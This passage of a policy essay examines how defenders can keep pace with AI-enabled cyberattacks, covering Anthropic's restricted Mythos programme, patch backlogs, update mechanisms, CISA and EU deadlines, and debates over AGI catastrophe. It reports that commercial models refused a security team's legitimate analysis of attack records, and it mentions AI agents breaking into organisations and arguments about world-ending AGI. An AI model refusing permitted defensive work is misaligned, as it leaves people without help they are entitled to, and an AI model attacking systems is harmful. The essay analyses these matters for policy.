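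Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The public therefore got the technology nine weeks after Glasswing began, but without its most dangerous abilities. In November the newest unrestricted version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, was still available only to vetted users.

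### From findings to installed fixes

Partners found flaws quickly, with more than 10,000 serious ones by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Most Firefox users get updates automatically, so those fixes probably reached them soon. There is no public total of how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

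More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May count of reports and patches comes from a notice that Openwall (2026) reproduced, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
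| Patch installed by users | Not known | Not known |

By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, which was fewer than 2% of all candidate flaws. Most candidates had not reached maintainers, because people have to check them first. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had published without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The age of the reports no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Meanwhile the number of reported but unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

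Outsiders have also questioned the data. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger but 421 on its dashboard. Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these figures against the public ledger. If the maintainers are right about severity, many of the unpatched flaws matter less than the totals suggest.

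Anthropic also warns that its count does not show how widely people have installed the patches, so the number of machines that Glasswing has protected is unknown.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In less than five months, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, though defenders' head start was longer for attacks that need more than a working exploit.

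Some attackers may have had a shorter wait for access. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch. Each additional recipient creates another opportunity for such a leak.

Five months would be enough for most software patches in the basic timing model, but that model assumes that a patch already exists. Glasswing's defenders first had to find the flaws, check them and persuade somebody to write the fixes.

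### OpenAI and the federal clearinghouse

OpenAI chose to give more defenders access. Its trusted access programme checks applicants and offers those who qualify several levels of access, which can include GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with stronger security abilities. OpenAI calls this approach "controlled acceleration" and has proposed extending it to allied democracies. Ee and Kraprayoon object that neither company has a concrete plan for using this access to protect the organisations that most need protection.

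The US government has concentrated on handling software flaws after they are found. On 14 July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that an executive order had established in June. According to Steptoe (2026), the clearinghouse's tasks under the order include preventing duplicate scans, confirming reported flaws, and deciding which to fix first. Jamison (2026) reports that in August CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them.

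Gold Eagle could save maintainers from reading duplicate reports of the same flaw, but it does not give them more people to write patches. It mainly coordinates the work and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports, but gave no figures for faster repairs or prevented attacks.

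Small utilities may benefit indirectly from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, takes part and plans to pass useful findings to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey's model shows what a period of exclusive access can achieve. Suppose that a selected defender finishes deploying protection at a constant rate $u$, that adversaries obtain an adequate substitute for the model at a constant rate $s$, and that the developer releases the model to everyone at time $T$. The defender gets an exclusive head start only by finishing before both the adversaries and the release. The probability of this is

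$$\int_0^T u\,e^{-ut}\,e^{-st}\,dt=\frac{u}{u+s}\left(1-e^{-(u+s)T}\right).$$

This is the race over a single flaw from the timing model, with a time limit added.

Suppose defenders need ten months on average and adversaries need five, so $u$ is 0.1 per month and $s$ is 0.2 per month. The first column of results uses these rates, and each of the other two columns changes one rate.

| Months before release | Original rates | Defenders twice as fast | Adversaries half as fast |
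|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 28% | 16% |
| 6 | 28% | 45% | 35% |
| 12 | 32% | 50% | 45% |
| No release | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The term in brackets is always below one, so a longer window cannot raise the probability above $u/(u+s)$. At the original rates, a one-year window already gives 32%, and an unlimited window would add only one percentage point, because one side or the other has almost certainly finished within a year.

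Doubling the defenders' speed or halving the adversaries' speed raises the limit to 50%. But when the window is short, faster defenders help far more, because adversaries seldom find a substitute within two months anyway. In Commey's extreme case, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A year of exclusive access then gives an 11% chance of success, almost the maximum.

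Glasswing's open-source figures allow a rough estimate of $u$. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched about 3.2 reported flaws a day, while an average of about 3,000 were waiting for a patch. Each flaw therefore had roughly a 3% chance of being patched in any month, which implies an average wait of 30 months. If adversaries needed five months, maintainers would publish a patch first only 14% of the time, however long the window lasted.

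That estimate is probably too pessimistic for serious flaws, because maintainers are likely to fix those first and Anthropic does not detect every fix. An attacker with a similar model might also never find the same flaw. However, the estimate counts a flaw as fixed when the patch is released, and users take longer to install it.

The formula also treats any public release as the end of defenders' head start. The release of Fable 5 ended it only partly, because the model's safeguards block much of what an attacker would want. The formula also describes one typical deployment, in which nothing leaks and every patch works.

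### Whom withholding delays

Most defenders are not among the selected few. They have to find a substitute too, and may be slower than a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency that can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries. Commey compares the two groups by asking who still lacks the capability after time $t$. If a group obtains substitutes at rate $\lambda$, the share without one is

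$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

In Commey's illustrative example, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders still have no substitute. Withholding keeps the capability from a larger share of defenders than of adversaries whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

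This does not mean the developer should release the model, because release would also give the capability to the remaining 39% of adversaries, who may do more harm with it than the defenders can prevent. Opportunistic attackers would hardly ever find a substitute themselves, but nearly all of them would gain the capability at once if the model were released. The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model.

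Commey puts these effects into a larger model and compares four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions and are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey narrows or widens the ranges, the share for controlled access varies from 8% to 32%. The results mainly show that the choice depends on quantities nobody has measured well, especially how quickly each group finds a substitute and how quickly defenders turn access into protection.

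### The case for wider access

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack with leading commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers. The case shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also delay defenders during an emergency, though Commey cautions that it is only one case and that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

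Small organisations also depend on what those selected for early access tell them. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had already allowed partners to share important findings outside the programme.

Besides widening access, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose the most exposed defenders, pay for tools that suit their needs, and send engineers to install the tools. Their plan would address the shortage of skilled people at small organisations, which access to a model alone cannot do. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building digital copies of those systems to test the tools on.

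Large suppliers are still a sensible place to start, because a single fix from Microsoft or Apple can protect millions of customers who could never have used Mythos Preview. The benefit is smaller where customers install updates late or run software that no Glasswing partner maintains.

Anthropic has since tried to give more people the benefits of the model without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic plans to put the model inside other companies' security products in the same way. A hospital could then benefit through a product it already uses. Providers would still need to check their customers, since a list of flaws in open-source software is also useful to an attacker.

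### The case for longer restriction

Supporters of a longer delay can point to the thousands of reported flaws that still have no patch. Anyone with a similar model might find them independently. Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people often find the same problems.

They can also question how ready the safeguards were in June. On 2 June Anthropic said that it did not have strong enough safeguards to release such a model generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had tested the model internally and with outsiders, and had deliberately made its safeguards cautious even though they would block some legitimate work.

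Restricting Mythos for longer would be most effective against opportunistic attackers. The PaperCut attacker used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model well behind the frontier, which suggests that such attackers use whatever is easily available. But a Chinese company published GLM-5.3, and Anthropic could not have delayed its release by restricting Mythos for another year.

Defenders who rely on these models can also lose access to them. In June, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, which took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Access returned after nearly three weeks, at first for a set of American organisations. A hospital or bank outside the United States that relied on such a model for its defence would have had no say in the decision.

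### Who chooses the recipients

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members, most of them large American companies. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that much of the world's critical software and infrastructure is in other countries. The company has since published its entry rules in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals can apply for the lowest of three levels, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can apply for the higher levels, which require measures such as background checks and control over the devices that staff use. The US government helps review applications for the highest level, which covers offensive tests of systems such as power grids.

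These rules exclude some of the organisations that most need help. A utility with poor security is a bad place to put a powerful hacking tool, since an attacker who breaks in could use it. That is a good reason to give such organisations finished patches or a service run by someone else instead.

A developer's own interests can also affect whether it restricts or releases a model. Restricting a model protects revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it improves security. Releasing one can win users while others bear the harm. Commey therefore advises against treating a developer's preference as a guide to what is best for society. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects such as Glasswing.

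Commey wants the length of the early-access window to depend on results such as tested patches and protected systems, with support for organisations that could not deploy the patches alone. That would make it harder to present privileged access as a public benefit. But it would also weaken the pressure that Arora, Telang and Xu wanted a deadline to put on vendors, because vendors could delay the release by patching slowly. A developer could limit this problem by also setting a final date and publishing which milestones the recipients had missed.

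## Automatic fixes, secure defaults and legal deadlines

Delaying a model's release gives organisations more time to protect themselves, but each still has to decide to use that time. Adoption lags have shortened most where a few companies could make the decision for millions of owners. The table lists measures roughly in order of how many separate decisions they require, starting with the fewest.

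| Measure | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Repair of a cloud service | The provider, once |
| Network filter | The provider, once, for everyone already behind the filter |
| Automatic update | The software's maker, once, though the user may have to restart |
| Memory-safe code | The developers, once for a whole class of flaws, then whoever installs the new version |
| Free, self-renewing web certificate | Each website or its hosting company, once |
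| AI-written patch | The maintainer, then every owner |
| Legal deadline | Every owner or manufacturer, by a set date |

### One fix for millions of machines

Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared four browsers in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009). The last column shows the medians calculated from their results, using the constant rate assumed in the basic timing model.

| Browser | How it updated | Users with the new version after 21 days | Implied median |
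|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently | 97% | 4 days |
| Firefox | Asked the user | 85% | 8 days |
| Safari | Through Apple's general updater | 53% | 19 days |
| Opera | The user installed it by hand | 24% | 53 days |

If attackers were ready after five days, about 43% of Chrome users would still be exposed, compared with 94% of Opera users. Google has since shortened the time between a fix appearing in Chrome's public source code, where anyone can read it, and the update reaching users. That gap fell from about 35 days to 15 when Google began issuing security updates every two weeks, and in 2023 Google switched to weekly updates. An update still takes effect only when the user restarts the browser.

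Phones update quickly when one company controls both the hardware and the software. In June 2025 Apple reported that 82% of iPhones ran the version of its operating system released nine months earlier. Fewer than 5% of Android devices had the latest Android seven months after its release, because each phone maker first has to adapt it. These figures exaggerate the difference in security, since Google can also update parts of the software on older Android phones through its app store. Neither company can do much to protect phones that no longer get updates.

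Anyone who controls an update channel can also harm all its users at once. CrowdStrike did so by accident, and in 2020 Russian spies did so deliberately by hiding malicious code in an update that about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed. A maker can limit accidents by sending each update to a small share of machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1%, its faulty file might have crashed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Staging leaves the other machines vulnerable for somewhat longer, and it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious update seemed to work normally.

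Cloud providers can repair a service without waiting for customers to act. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found that the 100 busiest websites were all safe within 48 hours. Among the million most popular sites, 11% of those using encryption were still vulnerable at that point, and about 3% a month later. But customers still have to patch software they install themselves, such as PHP on a rented bare server. A provider's failures can also affect many customers at once. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automation disrupted thousands of companies for much of a day.

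### Blocking an attack before the patch

A network filter inspects requests on their way to a website and drops those that look like a known attack. Cloudflare had advance notice of the React2Shell flaw and switched on a filter for its customers on 2 December 2025, the day before the flaw and its patch became public. Those customers had some protection immediately, while half of the exposed systems elsewhere still had no patch a week later.

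A filter recognises only the forms of an attack that its developers thought of. Vercel, which maintains a website toolkit affected by React2Shell, offered researchers $50,000 for each new way around its filter and paid about $1 million in total. Filters also can't stop attacks that don't pass through them, such as one from inside an office network. Changes to filtering systems can also break many websites at once. On 5 December, while Cloudflare was adjusting its systems to catch more React2Shell attacks, it sent a related change to its whole network within seconds. For about 25 minutes, the change broke websites that carried 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

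Some security specialists want organisations to rely more on such measures than on patches. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk by Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec, who said that the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after disclosure. He also cited a tracker in which the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and is projected to fall to a minute in 2027. The projection extends a short trend and shouldn't carry much weight. But O'Brien's preferred defences, such as letting only approved programs run, have the advantage that an organisation can set them up before anyone knows about the flaw.

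Containing an attack still depends on people. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026, the institute detected them after 19 minutes but took 19 hours to start responding and another nine hours to contain the attack.

### How the web became encrypted

Website encryption keeps other people on a network from reading or altering what a visitor sees. Netscape introduced it in 1995, but twenty years later browsers still loaded most pages without it. To use it, a website's owner had to buy a certificate (a file that proves the site's identity), install it by hand and remember to renew it.

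| Date | Event | Share of Firefox page loads with encryption |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | The non-profit Let's Encrypt starts offering free certificates to everyone | About 40% |
| January 2017 | Chrome warns about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords | About 50% |
| June 2017 | | 58% |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every unencrypted page "Not secure" | |
| February 2020 | Let's Encrypt issues its billionth certificate | 81% |

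Web encryption spread about as much in four years as it had in the previous twenty. Let's Encrypt's software obtains and renews certificates automatically, which let hosting companies switch encryption on for all their customers. By 2020 the organisation served 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff. The browser warnings gave site owners a reason to act, because visitors could now see when a site lacked encryption. Visitors can't see when most other security measures are missing.

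Other causes contributed alongside the two measures. Google had begun ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and some of the largest sites switched to encryption for their own reasons. Measuring by page loads also gives popular sites more weight, so these figures provide little evidence about small, neglected ones.

A central supplier of certificates can make mistakes on the same scale. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found that a bug had affected three million certificates, which industry rules required it to cancel within five days. Owners replaced 1.7 million in time. Let's Encrypt left many of the others valid past the deadline because cancelling them would have broken the sites that used them.

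### Fixes written by AI

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11. Because the totals combine seven systems' results, they probably overstate what one system could do.

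Getting a patch accepted by open-source maintainers is harder than passing a contest's automated scoring. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began sending maintainers finished patches as well as reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 accepted patches at launch. According to a later running count by Trail of Bits, the project's engineers had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written 679 patches. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were still open. The count has no category for rejected patches, so it can't show how often maintainers refuse one.

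Maintainers had therefore accepted 70% of the patches, but only 23% of the issues had an accepted fix. Two thirds of the issues had no patch at all, even though the programme had paid engineers and OpenAI's models to write them. It still did better than Anthropic's open-source programme, where maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November. Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports on Anthropic's dashboard, so they had seen most of the flaws that remained unpatched. Supplying the patch probably helps, but the two programmes also differ in their projects and in how long maintainers have had to fix the flaws.

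Google's AI agent CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that Google would attach CodeMender's patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs with malformed input. The service covers memory errors in C and C++ programs. CodeMender tests each patch, Google's engineers review it, and projects that restrict AI-written code don't receive the patches.

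One reason for that caution, as Kilian and Ingram acknowledge, is that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Maintainers also told OpenAI that they get too many low-quality reports. Garrity reports that, of five findings Anthropic's Mythos produced for curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

### Why a correct fix still waits

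Even a correct patch can break something else, so owners have to test it. Testing is hard on the customised equipment that hospitals and utilities often have. Writing the patch would take 45 minutes, less than 0.1% of the 43 days that organisations typically needed to install one everywhere.

The contest's systems include tools for checking patches, which could shorten the testing, but few infrastructure operators have adopted them. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their networks, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, working with hospitals and their suppliers through the US health department.

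AI also gives owners more fixes to install. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft's monthly update for November fixed a record 1,235 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Bundling lets an owner accept many fixes with one decision, but one faulty fix can make the owner delay the whole bundle. If each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something on a given network, a bundle of 100 would have about a 1% chance of doing so and a bundle of 1,235 about a 12% chance. The real risk is lower because no customer runs every product that Microsoft fixes.

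### Removing a whole class of flaws

Developers can avoid some of this work by writing software that needs fewer patches. In C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory it should be using, and attackers can often use that to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each estimated that such errors caused about 70% of the serious security flaws in their software.

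Replacing old code is slow because there is so much of it. In 2024 CISA and its partners examined 172 important open-source projects and found that 52% contained code in a memory-unsafe language. Google made faster progress on Android by leaving most of the old code alone and writing new code in Rust. This worked because flaws are concentrated in new code, since people gradually find and fix those in older code. Google estimated that five-year-old code had between a third and a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. The sharp fall in Android's memory errors still took six years, even though Google controlled the code and could pay for the change.

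AI could speed this up. DARPA has funded research on automatic translation from C to Rust since 2024, and in 2025 a senior Microsoft engineer, Galen Hunt, set a goal of one million translated lines per engineer per month. Microsoft later described this as a research project, so the goal doesn't show how fast companies will replace their code. A quicker option is to add safety checks to the old code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Unveils CodeMender, an AI that Auto-Fixes Software Flaws* describes how CodeMender did this for parts of libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers had used against iPhones. Such a check normally stops the program when it catches an error, so an attacker may still be able to crash it.

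Rewriting software also introduces new bugs. In 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu replaced a set of basic system tools with Rust versions. A bug in the new date command kept some machines from automatically checking for updates, including security updates.

### Deadlines for American agencies

A legal deadline leaves the work with each organisation but makes it harder to postpone. In November 2021 CISA began its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix new entries, usually within two weeks. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

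The order seems to have helped anyway. CISA reported in 2023 that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among local governments and infrastructure operators, which didn't have to comply. Bitsight, a company that scans organisations from the outside, found in 2024 that federal agencies were over 50% more likely than others to meet CISA's deadlines. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadline, because agencies also receive monitoring tools and help from CISA. Bitsight also found that organisations in general took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. The list itself may help people choose what to patch, but they would have reason to fix these flaws faster even without it, because attackers are already using them.

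In June 2026 CISA replaced this order and an older one with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which cites attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change. The urgency of each fix now depends on whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives them full control of the system. The figures for the new time limits come from a summary by Paubox, an email security company, and the figure for the 2019 limit comes from Automox, a patching company.

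| Order | Flaws | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Serious flaws on systems open to the internet | 15 days |
| 2021 | Known exploited vulnerabilities | About two weeks |
| 2026 | All four answers are yes | Three days |
| 2026 | Lower risk | Two weeks or two months, with the least serious deferred |

The shortest deadline applies only when there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw. CISA confirmed the exploitation of PHP2Shell on 26 October, so a three-day limit starting then would have ended on 29 October, after an attacker had broken into 24 firewalls. Under the new order, each flaw is also assessed separately. O'Brien warns that AI models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and agencies may now leave those minor flaws until later.

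The new approach will reach private companies that sell cloud services to the federal government, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. The order does not bind state governments or infrastructure operators, although CISA "strongly encouraged" them to follow it, according to AFCEA.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead of owners. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must file a final report within 14 days of having a fix, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Jones Day (2026) notes that these reporting rules cover products already on sale, while most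 other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

Those later duties are meant to make prompt patching the default. EU law requires free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Manufacturers should supply security fixes separately from new features where they can, so that customers who dislike the new features can still install the fixes. Consumer products will normally have to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out.

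The automatic-update rule does not cover industrial equipment where an update could interfere with operations. That exemption is sensible, but this equipment has the longest adoption lag. The main duties apply only to products that manufacturers sell from December 2027. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them evenly, three quarters of those in use at that date will still be running in December 2032. The law sets exact deadlines for manufacturers' reports but only requires them to provide fixes without delay, and it cannot make customers install those fixes.

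By late November 2026 the EU had not changed the Act's main dates, and companies were still waiting for most of the technical standards that will explain how to comply. The first appeared on 18 November and more than 30 others were in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. In July the Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months to meet their 2026 deadlines, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would let companies report incidents under several EU laws in one place but, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, would not change the reporting deadlines.

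The reporting system creates a new risk, because one platform will hold details of flaws that attackers are using and manufacturers haven't yet fixed. The law requires confidentiality and lets national authorities delay passing on a sensitive report, but breaking into the platform would still be valuable to any attacker.

### The year 2000 repairs

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies around the world repaired the important ones in time. The White House budget office tracked more than 6,000 critical federal systems and told agencies to finish repairing them by the end of March 1999.

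| Date | Critical US federal systems ready |
|---|---|
| May 1998 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The timing model assumes that a constant share of the remaining systems is fixed in each period, so progress slows as fewer remain, but here it sped up as the deadline approached. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the work, of which the federal government spent more than $8 billion.

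Few serious failures followed. One of the worst was caused by a faulty fix, which disrupted the processing of American spy satellite data for several days. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because countries that did far less also had little trouble. But those countries may have depended less on old custom-built software, and they could install fixes that foreign suppliers had already developed. Both sides can be partly right, since some systems clearly needed repair, and owners who were unsure about others had little reason to risk skipping them.

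Defenders against AI-enabled attacks lack most of the conditions that made the year 2000 repairs possible. Everyone knew the date decades ahead and nobody could postpone it, whereas estimates of when attackers will gain a capability can be wrong by months. Governments can set deadlines, but they can also move them, as the United States did with its DNA screening rules. The year 2000 work was also finite. Programmers knew what kind of error to look for and could test a repaired system by setting its clock forward. Defenders can't test systems against next year's attacks this way, and a finished repair doesn't stop an attacker from looking for another flaw.

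Liability was also clearer for the year 2000 bug. A company whose computers failed on 1 January 2000 could hardly claim surprise, and American regulators had already made listed companies tell investors how prepared they were. A company that suffers a cyberattack can blame a criminal, and its customers often bear most of the loss. Governments could change this by requiring companies to disclose how much of their equipment is unpatched, which would be easier than predicting the date of an attack. Companies would have to publish only totals, because a list of vulnerable systems would also help attackers choose their targets.

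## The argument that gradual protection fails on speed

Automatic updates, legal deadlines and early access for defenders all shorten adoption lag, but none of them eliminates it. Some people conclude that protection built up by thousands of separate organisations will come too late, however good each defence is. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. Adequate defences are feasible.
2. Dangerous AI capability reaches hostile actors within a short time.
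3. Too few systems and people will have the defences by then.
4. The harm done before coverage catches up can be catastrophic or irreversible.
5. Neither delaying the spread of the capability nor protecting the most important targets first closes the gap.

Therefore gradual protection fails, because it is too slow.

An open gap leads to disaster only if an attack succeeds while it is open. Suppose the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 2% in each year that the gap lasts. The chance is then $1-0.98^5$, or nearly 10%, over five years and about 4% over two. Defences that arrive after two years instead of five are still late, but they remove more than half of the risk. The premises therefore show that gradual protection leaves some danger. Whether that counts as failure depends on how much danger remains and whether any alternative would leave less.

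### Who accepts which premise

*AGI Ruin*, by Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world with AGI, five others will be able to. He argues that if the most powerful developers all hold back, they only postpone that date, unless progress in chips and software stops everywhere. He also argues that building a weak but safe system doesn't help, because a competitor can still build a dangerous one six months later.

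Yudkowsky concludes that whoever has AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large step that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He does not advocate this and uses it only to show how powerful the act would have to be. *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* gives a broader definition, under which a pivotal act ends the period when random people could suddenly kill everyone with AGI or biological weapons.

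The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first careful developer has to stop the others by force. He argues that well before a developer has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology. Critch uses the term "pivotal process" for a change that many states and companies each carry out in part, though he does not claim that they will manage to coordinate it.

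Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that defensive coverage is too low where the harm would be worst. Operators leave infrastructure software unpatched for years or decades, and an engineered pathogen could spread long before anyone developed a cure. They hope instead to keep offensive AI capability from terrorists by controlling chips and model weights, but Toner expects those controls to weaken as training gets cheaper.

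In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think restrictions can keep a capability from the public for a few months at most, and that one breakthrough in cheap training could make those restrictions useless. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example by using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying people who report flaws, and improving the screening of DNA orders.

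But if attackers are only a few months behind, a programme that takes years to reach every hospital will also be late. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow organisational changes that delay everyone else. They also call American policy on resilience "underwhelming" and blame the federal government's difficulty in passing laws, allocating money and coordinating its agencies. Their plan therefore depends on the government acting much faster than they say it does now.

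Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up protective technologies, especially those that do not concentrate power. He calls this "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he says the most compelling criticism of the idea is about speed. Critics grant that people could build all these defences in half a century, but say AGI may be only three years away. Buterin proposes two ways to gain time. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. The second, if liability is not enough, is an emergency cut of 90 to 99% in the world's computing power for one or two years.

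The most general form of the worry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have little ability to prevent crimes in advance or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's definition of devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a long-lasting fall of more than half in global output. Much stronger policing and global governance would protect against many such dangers. But a reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* stresses that Bostrom argues for these measures only to the degree that the hypothesis is likely to be true, and that he also discusses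 their dangers.

| | Accepts | Rejects or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Fast spread, irreversible harm, failure of delay | Feasible defences against a hostile superhuman AI |
| Critch | Irreversible harm if careless projects continue | Failure of delay, since regulators could act on evidence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Low coverage, catastrophic harm | Fast spread to terrorists, if states control chips and weights |
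| Kapoor and Narayanan | Feasible defences, fast spread | Low coverage, if governments invest in resilience |
| Buterin | Feasible defences, catastrophic harm | Low coverage, if defenders have strong AI too; failure of delay |
| Bostrom | Catastrophic harm from some possible technologies | Feasible defences in every case |

### Harm that defenders can learn from

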